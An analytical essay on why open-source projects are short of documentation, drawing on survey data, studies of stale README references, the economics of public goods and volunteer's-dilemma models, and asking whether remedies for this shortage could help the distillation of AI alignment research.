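# Why open-source software lacks documentation, and what its remedies suggest for explaining alignment research

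## Software documentation, research distillation and the comparison between them

Open-source software is code published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Its documentation is the text, from reference pages to tutorials, that helps people use, understand or contribute to it. Projects commonly have less documentation than their users want, and nearly all respondents to a 2017 survey by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, shared this complaint.

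People who work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, similarly complain that good explanations of their field's results are rare. They call the work of explaining existing results distillation. Open source has tried to remedy its shortage of documentation with grants for writers, permanent jobs and points for volunteers, among other things. If the two shortages have the same causes, alignment research could learn from those attempts.

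### Who writes open-source software

Hobbyists probably write only a small part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, counted 227 employers behind version 6.19, which came out in February 2026 after 70 days of work. Intel's staff wrote 11.1% of the changes and Google's 7.7%. Developers with no employer wrote 3.9%, and developers whose affiliation LWN could not determine wrote another 9.8%, so volunteers probably wrote at most one change in seven.

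Most projects look nothing like this. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reported that nearly half of critical open-source software depends on only one or two maintainers. Other projects have perhaps never been opened by anyone but the person who started them. GitHub counted 395 million public and open-source repositories in its *Octoverse* (2025) report (a repository holds one project's files and their history). These include abandoned exercises as well as software that banks run on. The number of possible helpers is growing too. About 36 million developers joined GitHub in 2025, 5.2 million of them from India, according to its *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026).

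A maintainer decides what goes into a project and keeps it working. A contributor is anyone who has given something back to it, such as code, a translation or a corrected typo. Contributors usually do this through a pull request, a proposed change for a maintainer to review. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, describes the steps. The contributor copies the repository, edits the copy, runs the project's tests, opens the request and waits. The maintainer may ask for changes, accept the work, decline it or never reply.

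Documentation goes through the same process as code, so a new tutorial takes a maintainer's time even when a volunteer writes all of it. The handbook describes the non-code parts of a project as often the most neglected. It also cites research by Igor Steinmacher and other computer scientists, who found that 28% of casual contributions to open source are documentation. Both can be true because the handbook's examples of such contributions are typo fixes, reformatting and translation. Plenty of people will correct existing pages, but it remains unclear who will write the missing ones.

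### The kinds of documentation

"Documentation" covers several kinds of writing that share little except their subject. *Diátaxis* (Procida, 2026), a widely used scheme for organising technical documentation, sorts them by whether the text guides what the reader does or adds to what the reader knows, and by whether the reader is studying or at work. The four resulting kinds are tutorials, how-to guides, reference and explanation. Contributor guides, which are for people who want to change the software, fall outside the scheme and make a fifth kind.

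To illustrate the differences, suppose that a library (a collection of ready-made code) includes a function called `load_table(path, separator=",")`. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. This one opens a text file of rows and columns and returns a table.

| Kind | The reader's situation | What it would contain on `load_table` |
|---|---|---|
| Reference page | At work, needs a fact | `path` is the location of the file; `separator` is the character between columns, by default a comma; the function returns a table, or stops with an error if the file does not exist |
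| How-to guide | At work, has a particular goal | "How to load a file that uses semicolons": set `separator=";"`, then check that the number of columns is right |
| Tutorial | Studying, learns by doing | A lesson in which the reader types three lines into a new file, loads it, sees the table appear and adds up a column |
| Conceptual explanation | Studying, wants to know why | Why the function reads the whole file into memory at once, what that costs with very large files, and what the designers considered instead |
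| Contributor guide | Wants to change the function | How to set up a copy of the code, which tests to run, and the rule that a new option needs a new line on the reference page |

Many projects also have a README, a front page that explains what the software is for and how to start using it. A small project may have no other documentation.

The kinds of documentation interfere with one another when mixed. Putting the reasons about memory into the tutorial spoils the lesson, because a beginner trying to get three lines to load does not yet want them. Procida advises one short remark and a link instead. The kinds also take different amounts of work. Programmers can generate much of a reference page automatically from notes in the code. A tutorial has to work at every step for every reader without a teacher, and a software change that alters one step can force revisions throughout. Conceptual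 explanation requires knowing why the designers made their choices, and often only they know. A project can therefore have complete reference pages and still not give a newcomer enough help, so the claim that a project "has documentation" is hard to interpret.

### Distillation, research debt and alignment research

*Distillation and pedagogy*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of alignment takes place, defines distillation as "taking a complex subject, and making it easier to understand". (Machine-learning engineers also use the word, in an unrelated sense, for training a small AI model on the outputs of a large one.) One commenter on the forum objected that a chemist distils by removing everything except the concentrate, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof usually adds examples, diagrams and a second way of looking at it. Another proposed "dilution" as a better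 word.

The usage goes back to *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in the online machine-learning journal *Distill*. It defines research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labour is the effort of getting an idea from one person to another, and whatever the explainer doesn't do is left to the reader. The explainer does their share once, while every reader does theirs separately, so leaving work to the reader might be fair with an audience of one but adds up across a large one. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so by the essay's arithmetic, saving each of them one second saves roughly 30 hours in total.

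Olah and Carter count three things as debt: bad prose, ideas that nobody has fully digested, at least in public, and clumsy notation that makes a subject harder to think about, even for experts. They therefore insist that distillation is more than polish. A good explanation often changes the idea, and they think producing one can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

The best-known statement of the need for distillation in alignment research is *Call For Distillers* (2022), by the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth rates many technical alignment researchers as bad to mediocre at writing up their ideas, and gives an example from personal experience. After working out the rough mathematics of a result on what makes an abstraction a good summary of a system, Wentworth spent about two months finding a decent way to explain it before publishing, and was still not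 satisfied with the explanation.

The post describes two jobs. An "independent" distiller picks published work and explains why people wanted the result and the intuition behind the argument, using new examples. An "adjunct" distiller works with one researcher or a small team and writes up their thinking as it develops. In the terms of the table above, both jobs are mostly conceptual explanation, with some tutorial writing. Hardly any of the work resembles reference documentation, which in research is closer to what the original paper already provides.

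### The comparison as an argument

The economic concepts of public goods and free riding apply to both software documentation and research distillation. A public good, such as street lighting, is something that nobody can practically stop others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Free riding is benefiting from a public good without helping to provide it. The reasoning behind it, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, is that if others produce the good, I will have it anyway, and if they do not, my small contribution will not bring it about. When many people reason this way, economists expect underproduction, meaning that less of the good is supplied than its total benefit to users would justify.

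Explanations on the open web are public goods in both fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives scientific ideas as a standard example. For software, Dries Buytaert, who created the website-building system Drupal, argues in *Open Source is four kinds of economic goods* that released code behaves like a public good but a maintainer's attention does not, since an hour spent on one person's patch is an hour that nobody else gets. The same is true of the attention of whoever writes the explanation.

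With these terms the comparison becomes an argument:

1. A good explanation of a program or a research result is valuable to many people.
2. The cost of producing it falls on one person or a few, who already understand the subject and do not need the explanation themselves.
3. Those people get little in return. Readers do not pay, and colleagues give more credit for new code or new results.
4. Work that is costly to the few and poorly rewarded will be scarce, however much the many would value it. Explanations are therefore scarce in open-source software and in research.
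5. Some remedies have increased the supply of documentation for open-source software.
6. The causes of the shortage are sufficiently alike in the two fields for a remedy that acts on them in one to act on them in the other.
7. Remedies that worked for software may therefore work for research, including alignment research.

The comparison between software documentation and research distillation depends mostly on the claim that their shortages have similar causes. Explanations can be missing because the pay is too low or because too few people are able to write them. These causes look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. The comparison supports trying a remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy will work.

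Published comparisons of the two are brief. Olah and Carter model the term "research debt" on "technical debt", the programmers' name for shortcuts in code that cause trouble later. They spend a couple of sentences on the parallel and do not discuss documentation. A commenter on Wentworth's post remarked that the job on offer already exists as technical writing, and that a technical writer who specialises in mathematics could do it.

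### Where the comparison could fail

The most obvious difference between documentation and distillation is in what they explain. Anyone who doubts a line on the reference page for `load_table` can run the function and see. Some alignment research can be checked the same way, particularly experiments with published code. But much of the conceptual work is closer to a long dispute, in which people argue from different assumptions and retract, clarify and restart their arguments across blogs, talks and papers. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that in such a field it becomes unclear what a separate activity of "distilling" even is. Anyone who explains an unsettled argument has to take some view of it, and can't check that view by running a test.

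Software companies employ technical writers, who need not be the programmers behind the product. Olah and Carter argue that researchers cannot hand distillation to less skilled non-experts in this way, because refining an idea takes the same depth of understanding as coming up with it. Another of Wentworth's commenters observed that someone who sets out to explain a result may find that it is wrong, and is then doing original research. If that is common, paying for distillation draws on the same few people who produce the results, so more explanation means fewer new results. Wentworth is more hopeful about a division of labour, and some commenters expected that people who would not make strong researchers might do well as distillers.

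People who are willing to write explanations may still lack the skill to write good ones. A wave of distillation contests and training exercises followed Wentworth's call, and a later commenter judged some of the results great but many mediocre, to the point of flinching at the word "distillation" in a title. This is one reader's impression, but it suggests that producing more explanations could leave readers worse off if the good ones become harder to find.

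Credit may also work differently. An open-source licence gives everyone advance permission to rework the material, and nobody suspects the author of a how-to guide of claiming the function as their own. A commenter with a background in biology described rewriting a chapter of an academic handbook on ageing in livelier language, with full credit to its author, and asking an academic forum about the plan. Many of the replies called it plagiarism. The commenter conceded that an ambiguous use of "publish" had prompted some of these replies, and another participant thought that one sentence of acknowledgement would satisfy almost any academic. It is unclear how common the hostile reaction is, but a distiller who hopes for a research career would have reason to worry about it.

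Finally, the audiences differ in size, and the case for paying an explainer depends on size. Suppose an explanation takes a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours. With 100,000 readers, it saves as much time as it took if each reader saves about six seconds. With forty serious readers, a plausible number for a technical alignment result, each has to save half a working day. That might well happen, and the calculation leaves out the benefit to readers who would otherwise have given up altogether. But a popular library has millions of users, some of them companies with money and a direct interest in the software working. The software cases alone cannot show whether explanations of alignment research have a comparable group of beneficiaries who are able and willing to pay.

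## How short of documentation open source is

The comparison with alignment research assumes that open-source software is short of documentation. Plenty of evidence points that way, but much of it is weaker than the figures people quote from it suggest, and hardly any of it measures how much documentation is missing.

### GitHub's surveys

In a survey by GitHub (2017), 93% of respondents had observed incomplete or outdated documentation, and 60% of contributors said that they rarely or never worked on documentation. These figures come from a random sample of 5,500 people across more than 3,800 open-source repositories. The survey also collected answers from over 500 others through mailing lists and similar channels. GitHub drew the random sample by showing a dialog box to a small percentage of visitors to its site over eleven days in March 2017 (GitHub, 2024). Visitors were eligible if, within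 half an hour, they had looked at three projects or clicked three times in one.

Geiger (2017), in *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey*, tabulated the answers to every question for both samples combined. The 93% comes from a question about whether people had "ever observed" each of six discouraging experiences in an open-source project. Of the 3,822 people who answered the item on documentation, 3,559 said yes. One confusing page in a whole career was enough for a yes, so the figure doesn't measure how bad the documentation was or how much it hindered the reader. The comparison with the other items is more informative, since documentation was the most common complaint, ahead of no response (79%), dismissive responses (58%) and unwelcoming language (17%).

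The item's exact wording is uncertain. GitHub's summary has "incomplete or outdated documentation", while The Next Web's *Free software is suffering because coders don’t know how to write documentation* (2017) quotes it as "incomplete or confusing documentation", so the figure is poor evidence about outdated pages in particular. Every question was optional, and more than a third of the 6,029 participants left this one blank. The dialog box could reach only people who were already browsing repositories, so it missed anyone who had stopped visiting them for good because a tutorial was missing.

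The 60% is harder to interpret. In Geiger's counts, 58% of the whole sample rarely or never write documentation, compared with 37% for code. Some of this could be a sensible division of labour. A project with ten contributors may do very well if two of them write documentation and eight never do. About half of the respondents also rarely or never did project maintenance, which doesn't by itself show that projects lack maintenance. The answers don't show how much documentation projects need or why people avoid writing it, though a separate survey of contributors to scientific Python libraries looked at their reasons.

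GitHub's *Seven years of open source* (2024) reports that GitHub repeated the survey in August 2024, asking the same questions, and received 8,400 responses. The raw answers are free to download, but GitHub's published summaries concentrate on security, AI, funding and diversity, and give no figure for documentation problems. They do report that 72% of respondents use AI tools for "coding or documentation", but this does not separate the two. No one appears to have published an analysis of the 2024 answers on documentation either. The front page of the survey's repository, GitHub's *The Open Source Survey*, lists two reuses of the data, both from 2017. It is therefore unknown whether the 93% has since risen or fallen.

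### Other surveys and complaints

Intel (2024) asked about challenges in open source, which is a better guide to severity than asking whether someone has ever seen a bad page. Of its 666 respondents, 41% named documentation and onboarding, compared with 45% who named maintainer burnout. However, the documentation category combines two problems. The respondents also chose to answer a company's community survey, so the percentages may not hold for open source in general.

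People who look for documentation problems elsewhere find smaller numbers. *The Ultimate Configuration Management Tool?* (2025) examined roughly 24,000 posts about Ansible, a tool for setting up many computers at once, and judged that 1,301 of them (5.4%) reported a real problem with the documentation. Some users could not find a page on their topic, some found that the software behaved differently from its description, and others thought the description too vague to use. The share rose from about 4.2% in 2016–2020 to 10.9% in early 2025. The paper calls these estimates approximate. The documentation may have gotten worse, or people may now take their easier questions elsewhere and post only when the documentation has failed them.

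*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026), a paper on documentation changes by people and AI agents, summarises two studies of the kinds of problem documentation has. Aghajani and colleagues sorted 878 discussions and other records of documentation trouble into 162 types of issue, with outdated, incomplete and inconsistent information among the common ones. Prana and colleagues read the READMEs of 393 repositories and found that many explained in detail how to use the software but did not cover its purpose or whether anyone still worked on it. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) reports that practitioners in a later survey by Aghajani and colleagues also complained of too little time for documentation.

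Some evidence points the other way. *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025) reports a survey about code review, the checking of proposed changes before a project accepts them. In it, 51% of participants agreed that their project documented its review guidelines sufficiently. Maintainers were slightly more satisfied than contributors, and also less likely to consult the guidelines (55% against 79%). *Deciphering WONTFIX* (2025), a study of why maintainers reject the reports and requests that users file, describes most leading projects as having meticulous documentation and attributes many unnecessary questions to users who did not read it. This may well be true of leading projects, but they are a tiny part of open source. Maintainers also can't easily tell a user who never looked for the right page from one who looked and failed to find it, because both ask the same question.

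### Outdated references in project documentation

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, instead wrote a program that compares documentation with code. It reads a project's README and its wiki, an optional set of further pages on GitHub, and works as follows:

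1. It extracts every word or phrase that looks like the name of something in the code, such as a function or a variable.
2. It goes back to the code as it stood when someone last edited the page and counts how often each name occurred there.
3. It counts how often the name occurs in the current code.
4. If the name occurred then and occurs nowhere now, it flags the reference as outdated.

Suppose the library's maintainers rename `load_table` to `read_table` and nobody edits the README. The program flags the old name. If they instead keep the name but change the default separator from a comma to a semicolon, the README is just as wrong, but the program finds nothing.

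In June 2018 the developers of glog, a library owned by Google, renamed a setting in the code but left the old name on the installation page. Nobody noticed until Tan and colleagues reported the mismatch, and a maintainer then deleted the page.

They ran the program on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and on all of Google's projects there, using lists from June 2022:

| | Most popular projects | Google's projects |
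|---|---|---|
| Projects with at least one outdated reference | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Individual documents with one | 19.2% | 9.7% |
| Share of all references that were outdated | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Average time the references had been outdated | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Projects with an outdated reference at some point in their history | 82.3% | 29.7% |

The program misses many errors because it cannot detect an outdated picture or a wrong description of something that still exists. It also raises false alarms. When Tan and colleagues reported its findings to 15 Google projects, four agreed, four replied that the text was still right, and seven had not answered. In one false alarm, the developers had removed an installation option from the code, but some users still needed the instructions for it.

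The historical figures are probably too high. If developers accidentally delete a lot of files and restore them the next day, the program records many outdated references and then many repairs. Tan and colleagues say this is why about half of the recorded repairs came from changes to the code rather than to the documentation.

The current figures are solid enough to show that stale documentation is common in the best-known projects and can stay stale for years. They are little help in measuring missing documentation, because a page that nobody wrote cannot go out of date. In 73 of the 991 popular projects it finished analysing, the program found no reference that matched the code.

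### Champion and Hill's measure of underproduction

A count of errors does not show whether they are in important software. Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, looked for important software that gets too little care. Their example is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. Four core developers, all volunteers, were maintaining it in 2014, when researchers disclosed a serious security flaw in it called Heartbleed. In a market, high demand raises prices, which attracts producers. Volunteers choose their own tasks without a price signal, so their effort may not go to the software that most needs it.

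Champion and Hill tried their five-step method on Debian, a free operating system that contributors assemble from thousands of pieces of software called packages.

1. Choose a collection of software in which every item can be measured in the same way. They took 21,902 Debian packages.
2. Rank the items by quality. They used the speed at which maintainers resolve bug reports, allowing for how serious each bug is, and drew on the history of 461,656 bugs.
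3. Rank the items by importance. They used the number of installations on 201,484 computers whose owners had agreed to share this information.
4. Choose a baseline for what good alignment would look like. Theirs is that the two rankings should match, so that the most installed package is also the best maintained, and so on down to the bottom.
5. Measure how far each item departs from the baseline.

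Rank 1 goes to the slowest repairs or the fewest installations, and rank 21,902 to the fastest or the most. The underproduction factor of a package is then the natural logarithm of its importance rank divided by its quality rank:

U = ln(importance rank ÷ quality rank)

A package that ranks 20,000th in both quality and importance has U = ln 1 = 0, so its quality matches its importance. If it ranks 20,000th in importance but only 2,000th in quality, U = ln 10, or about 2.3, and Champion and Hill call it underproduced. If the ranks are swapped, U is about −2.3 and the package is overproduced.

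Many packages have had so few bugs that their quality rank is mostly guesswork. Two-thirds had ten or fewer. Champion and Hill's statistical model therefore starts from the repair rate across Debian and moves away from it only as a package's own bugs supply evidence. The model estimates a range of plausible values of U for each package, and they counted a package as underproduced only if the whole 95% range was above zero. At least 4,327 packages, or one in five, met this test. Many of the most underproduced were parts of the graphical desktop, including the program that manages a computer's power settings.

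To check the measure, they looked at how often someone other than the maintainer had to update a package, which Debian's contributors treat as a sign of trouble. The model predicts about 0.05 such updates for a package with U = 0 and about 0.5 for one with U = 5. They acknowledge that the check is not fully independent, because a popular package with old unresolved bugs is likely to attract outside repairs anyway.

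Champion and Hill's measure is purely relative, unlike underproduction in economics. It would rank some Debian packages as underproduced even if all were excellent, and only the worst relative to their popularity if all were terrible. It also measures software, not documentation, and a package whose maintainers fix bugs within a day may have no manual. Champion and Hill did not apply their five steps to documentation, but this could be done using, for example, a count of outdated references as a rough measure of quality.

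Their follow-up studies looked for causes and remedies. Champion and Hill (2024), in *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, compared packages in the same Debian data and found that older packages were more likely to be underproduced. In their full model, which covers about 2,300 packages, each extra year in Debian is associated with 40.6% higher odds of underproduction. Strictly, that figure applies to a package in a brand-new programming language, because the model allows the effect of age to shrink as the language gets older. A simpler model, which leaves out the language and covers about 6,450 packages, puts the increase in odds at about 15% a year.

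They had expected packages with more contributors to do better, but found the reverse. Each additional person who had uploaded versions of a package was associated with about 20% higher odds of underproduction, and having a team in charge made no clear difference. Perhaps nobody feels responsible when many people share a job, or perhaps troubled packages attract helpers. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about trying to fix neglected documentation by recruiting more volunteers.

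Champion and Hill (2025), in *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods*, studied the English Wikipedia, which is closer to documentation because it consists of explanatory text. They cite Warncke-Wang and colleagues' finding that over 40% of page views went to articles of lower quality than their popularity would predict. Tracking individual editors across some 42 million edits, they found that people shift towards popular, low-quality articles as they gain experience, though in their model of all contributors, those with accounts first move slightly away from such articles and turn towards them only after about 150 edits, which most people never reach. They conclude that keeping experienced contributors is one way to counter underproduction.

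Their quality score is based on an article's structure, such as its headings and references, so it doesn't measure how well the text explains its subject. Wikipedia's editors have also objected that some popular subjects are harder to write about. Similarly, poor documentation of a popular function could be due to a difficult subject as much as neglect.

### What documentation is worth to users

The shortage matters only if better documentation would help people a lot. GitHub's *Creating documentation to support developers*, from 2021, reports that developers are about 50% more productive when documentation is up to date, detailed, reliable and available in several formats. GitHub estimated this with a statistical model of survey answers and found about the same difference in open source and at work. Some of this association is probably because well-run projects have both better documentation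 and more productive people.

The 2017 survey provides less evidence about adoption than GitHub's claim that documentation is "highly valued" suggests. In the survey, 64% called an open-source licence very important in deciding whether to use a project, and by Geiger's counts, 82% thought a contributing guide at least somewhat important in deciding whether to contribute. But a licence is a legal text that projects usually copy whole, and it is hardly what people mean when they complain about documentation. Neither list of items to rate included tutorials, how-to guides or reference pages, so the survey can't show how much users value the documentation most likely to be missing.

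Tan and colleagues cite research by Steinmacher and others that outdated documentation demotivates newcomers. They also cite an estimate by Mendes and colleagues that poor documentation adds maintenance work equal to about 47% of the effort planned for developing the whole project. That estimate is mainly about requirements documents, which describe what software is supposed to do, so it is a weak guide to the value of a tutorial. Documentation probably helps its readers a great deal, but these figures are not a reliable measure of the value of what is missing.

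### Documentation inside companies

The little evidence on companies suggests that they are short of documentation too, so the cause may not be something particular to open source, such as its reliance on volunteers. Tan and colleagues cite two surveys, from 2003 and 2005, in which more than two-thirds of participants believed that the documentation of their systems was outdated. Both surveys predate GitHub, and most of the participants were probably describing software that belonged to an employer or a client. In 2021 GitHub found that repositories people use for work have READMEs considerably less often than open-source ones. It added that companies may keep the same information elsewhere, or rely on colleagues to pass it on in person.

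Only 5.4% of Google's projects had an outdated reference, against 28.9% of the most popular projects, but this is weak evidence that company ownership helps. The popular projects have far more documentation to go stale, with an average of about 220 references to code each, against about 26 for Google's. The gap is much narrower when measured per reference, with 3.9% outdated in the popular projects and 2.7% in Google's. Tan and colleagues, who made these counts, suggest that Google's projects do better because they are smaller. Google's projects are also open source, so we can learn little from them about the code that companies keep to themselves.

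None of this is a like-for-like comparison, because internal notes for colleagues differ from the manual of a product that customers pay for, and a company has more reason to take care over the manual. Still, if employees run short of documentation too, free riding among strangers is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the shortage in open source, because a company can order its staff to write documentation and keeps most of the benefit when they do.

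## The public-goods explanation

Economists have developed the theory of free riding more carefully than that of any other cause of the documentation shortage. The theory explains why useful software goes unwritten, but it doesn't by itself explain why documentation is scarcer than code, since both are free to use.

### The efficient amount of documentation

Suppose the library containing `load_table` lacks three how-to guides, each of which would take four hours to write. A guide to files that use semicolons would save 500 users five hours each, or 2,500 hours in total. A guide to files with missing columns would save 40 users an hour each. A guide to an old text format would save six users half an hour each, or three hours in total, which is less than the time it takes to write. The efficient choice is to write the first two guides and skip the third.

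The economist Paul Samuelson set out the general rule in 1954, which is to keep supplying a public good as long as the benefit of one more unit, added up over everyone who uses it, exceeds its cost. The benefits are added up because a single guide serves all 500 users at once. A loaf of bread feeds only the person who buys it, so only that person's benefit has to exceed its cost.

Nobody who might write the guide would receive all of its benefit. Maurer and Scotchmer (2006), in *Open Source Software*, a review of the economic research, describe the same problem among firms that build a shared program into their own products. A firm won't contribute if its own costs would exceed its own gains, even when the contribution would be worth far more to the firms as a group. They add that sharing code without payment suits developers who swap improvements. Royalties might work better where most users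 are not developers and give nothing back, because development costs may be too high for the contributors to bear alone. Most readers of a beginner's tutorial are users of this kind.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Work can go undone even when every user would gain from doing it personally, because each hopes that someone else will. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose each of n users will lose b = 10 hours to a bug in `load_table` unless someone fixes it, and any of them could fix it in c = 4 hours. They decide separately and at the same time whether to fix it.

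In one stable outcome, a particular user fixes the bug and the rest do nothing, but nothing determines who that user is. If the users are alike and can't talk to each other, the natural outcome to look for is one in which each of them leaves the bug alone with the same probability, q. That is stable only if fixing and waiting are equally attractive, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. The value of q follows in four steps:

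1. A user who fixes the bug gains b − c, here six hours, for certain.
2. A user who waits gains b unless the other n − 1 users all wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). The expected gain from waiting is therefore b(1 − q^(n−1)).
3. The two gains are equal when q^(n−1) = c/b.
4. Each user therefore waits with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n of them wait is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

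| Users affected | Chance that a given user fixes the bug | Chance that nobody does | Chance that two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 40% | 24% |

As the group grows, the exponent n/(n−1) approaches 1 and the chance of failure rises toward c/b, or 40%, but never exceeds it. In a large group, the time the job takes relative to its benefit therefore matters much more than the number of people waiting. If the fix took one hour instead of four, the chance of failure would stay below 10% in a group of any size.

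The dilemma still reduces what users gain. On average, ten users gain 60 hours in total, but they would gain 96 if they could rely on one of them to fix the bug. Part of the loss comes from bugs that nobody fixes, and part from bugs that more than one user fixes. Agrawal (2006), in *If Open Source Code Is a Public Good*, points out one benefit of free riding here, which is that programmers who hold back don't duplicate each other's work.

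Real projects do better than the formula suggests. Users can announce that they are working on a bug, and a user who waited can still fix it later. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a model by Bitzer and colleagues in which no one can wait forever, because people change jobs and their skills become outdated. The person who expects to benefit for longest realises that the others can outwait them and starts work at once.

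### Why documentation fares worse than code

The user who fixes the bug saves ten hours by doing so, but writing documentation saves its author no time. To write the guide to semicolons, a user must first spend five hours working out how to load such files, and by then no longer needs the guide. Writing it takes four more hours, so a self-interested user will not write it, even though it would save 500 later users five hours each. The chance that someone acts is therefore zero, compared with 60% in the volunteer's dilemma, because b is zero for everyone who is able to do the work.

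Code and documentation also differ in how much work remains after contributors have solved their own problem. Programmers who have fixed a bug for themselves need only share the fix. Maurer and Scotchmer cite an argument by Baldwin and Clark that releasing existing code is a separate decision that takes little effort, so a little goodwill may be enough to motivate it. A user who has solved a problem that documentation could explain still has to write down what they learned, so goodwill would have to motivate four hours of writing instead of ten minutes of uploading.

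This reasoning allows for some exceptions. People forget, so a programmer may write notes to consult next year and then publish them. Correcting a typo takes a minute, so even slight goodwill will produce plenty of corrections, which fits the many small repairs that casual contributors make to existing pages.

### Programmers who write for their own use

Johnson (2001), in *Economics of Open Source Software*, modeled programmers who also use what they write. Unlike the users in the volunteer's dilemma, they differ in how much they value the finished program (v) and in their cost of writing it (c), and each knows only their own v and c. If anyone writes the program, everyone can use it.

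According to Agrawal, a programmer writes the program if v − c exceeds πv, where v is the program's value to the programmer, c is the cost of writing it, and π is the chance that someone else will write it anyway. A programmer with v = 10 hours and c = 4 hours goes ahead if that chance is below 60%. With the same values, the chance that another user steps in is exactly 60% in the volunteer's dilemma, so users there are indifferent between writing the program and waiting. In Johnson's model, programmers with a high value and a low cost go ahead, and the rest free ride.

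The effect of having more programmers is less clear. Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, stress that in Johnson's model a larger group need not be more likely to produce the program, because free riding increases too. Maurer and Scotchmer report that an extra programmer typically does make success more likely. Both can be right, because a larger group is more likely to include an enthusiast but also gives everyone else more reason to wait. Maurer and Scotchmer also report that the number of programmers who do the work levels off as the group grows, and that total effort stays below the efficient amount.

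Neither newcomers nor experts pass Johnson's test for the guide to semicolons. The newcomer values it at five hours, but would need five hours to learn the subject and four more to write the guide. The expert could write it in four hours, but has no use for it. Geiger and co-authors, who interviewed contributors to scientific Python libraries, call this the paradox of documentation. Johnson wanted to explain, among other things, why certain useful programs don't get written. A manual for beginners is an extreme case of something useful mainly to people who can't produce it.

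Johnson also considered what happens when a program is divided into modules. Suppose programmer A needs three hours to write the module that reads files and nine to write the one that draws charts, while programmer B needs nine and three. Each module is worth five hours of work to each of them. Neither would write the whole program, which takes 12 hours and is worth ten. But A will write the file module and B will write the chart module, so both will have a complete program.

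Dividing up the work helps only if each part is worth someone's effort. Maurer and Scotchmer note that a project may fail if its costs are badly distributed across modules. The manual is an obvious candidate to be left undone, since every contributor can choose a more rewarding part. A company that sells the whole product compares its total benefit with its total cost, so it might include a manual that none of its programmers would have written unprompted.

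### Reputation, learning and helping other users

Many programmers write code that they don't need themselves, so economists have looked for other rewards. Lerner and Tirole emphasise reputation. A programmer may contribute to impress employers and investors or to earn the respect of other programmers, and Lerner and Tirole call these motives the signalling incentive. It is stronger when the relevant audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about the programmer's talent.

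Lerner and Tirole expected the signalling incentive to be weaker for documentation, easy-to-use interfaces and technical support than for operating systems and programming languages. A tutorial's readers are beginners, who seldom hire programmers. A clear tutorial also shows that its author can explain things, whereas most contributors want to show that they can program. Aspiring technical writers are an exception, since a good manual is the best evidence of their skill.

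Evidence from the Apache web server project is consistent with this. Maurer and Scotchmer cite a study by Hann and colleagues in which each promotion above the lowest rank in the project raised a programmer's salary by between 13.3% and 29.3%. The one rank open to people who only hunted for bugs had no measurable effect on salary. Bug hunting, like documentation, is useful but shows little programming talent.

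Lerner and Tirole also describe the Perl Institute, which supporters of the programming language Perl set up partly to ensure that less glamorous work such as documentation got done. The institute failed, but they suspect this had more to do with the personalities involved than with Perl's prospects. The episode therefore shows that people in the project saw the problem, but not that it was insoluble.

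Bitzer and colleagues, as summarised by Agrawal, argue that reputation cannot explain why people write small projects that nobody notices. They point instead to the need for the software, the fun of writing it and a culture of giving. An obscure README is no more visible than obscure code, so reputation does little to explain why people write the code but not the README.

*Open Source Software and the "Private-Collective" Innovation Model* (von Hippel and von Krogh, 2003) describes open source as a public good that people produce for private rewards. Under the usual private model, inventors pay for their own work and recover the cost through patents or copyright, which restrict everyone else's use. Under the usual collective model, people contribute to something that all can use, and organisers must discourage free riding. Open-source contributors pay for their own work and give away the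 result, but they benefit from doing the work in ways that free riders don't.

*Communal resources in open source software development* (Spaeth, Haefliger and colleagues, 2008) uses the private-collective model to answer an old objection to the theory of collective action. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need selective incentives, meaning rewards that go only to those who contribute. The objection is that someone has to pay for those rewards, and everyone would prefer that someone else did. The paper suggests that open source avoids this problem because the rewards are by-products of the work, so nobody has to fund them. In its case study of Freenet, a program that lets computers share files directly with one another, the rewards were reputation, control over the technology and opportunities to learn, and all three grew as people became more involved.

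Documentation probably earns less of each reward. Someone who writes a page has little say over how the software develops. Much of the learning comes before the writing, although people often discover while explaining something that they hadn't understood it. Learning might therefore reward newcomers who write documentation as they learn the software, and it matters to contributors in general. In the survey by Ghosh and colleagues that Maurer and Scotchmer cite, 70.5% of respondents said a wish to learn new skills motivated them.

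Open-source users do explain software to one another by answering questions, a practice that Lakhani and von Hippel studied. Maurer and Scotchmer report that, in this study, some volunteers helped others partly to learn about bugs, and 2% of the helpers gave half of the answers. An expert can answer a question in a few minutes for someone who wants the answer, whereas a documentation page takes hours to write and its author may never hear from a reader. Experts are therefore likely to write many answers and few pages, even though the next person with the same problem may have to ask again.

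The political scientist Steven Weber was more optimistic. He called open-source software "antirival", meaning that it becomes more valuable as more people use it, because some users report bugs and a few fix them. On this view, free riders do no harm and may become contributors. Weber also argued that large communities are more likely to contain "outliers", people with unusual interest and time to spare. Maurer and Scotchmer infer from this that a few members with unusual preferences can get even mundane tasks done.

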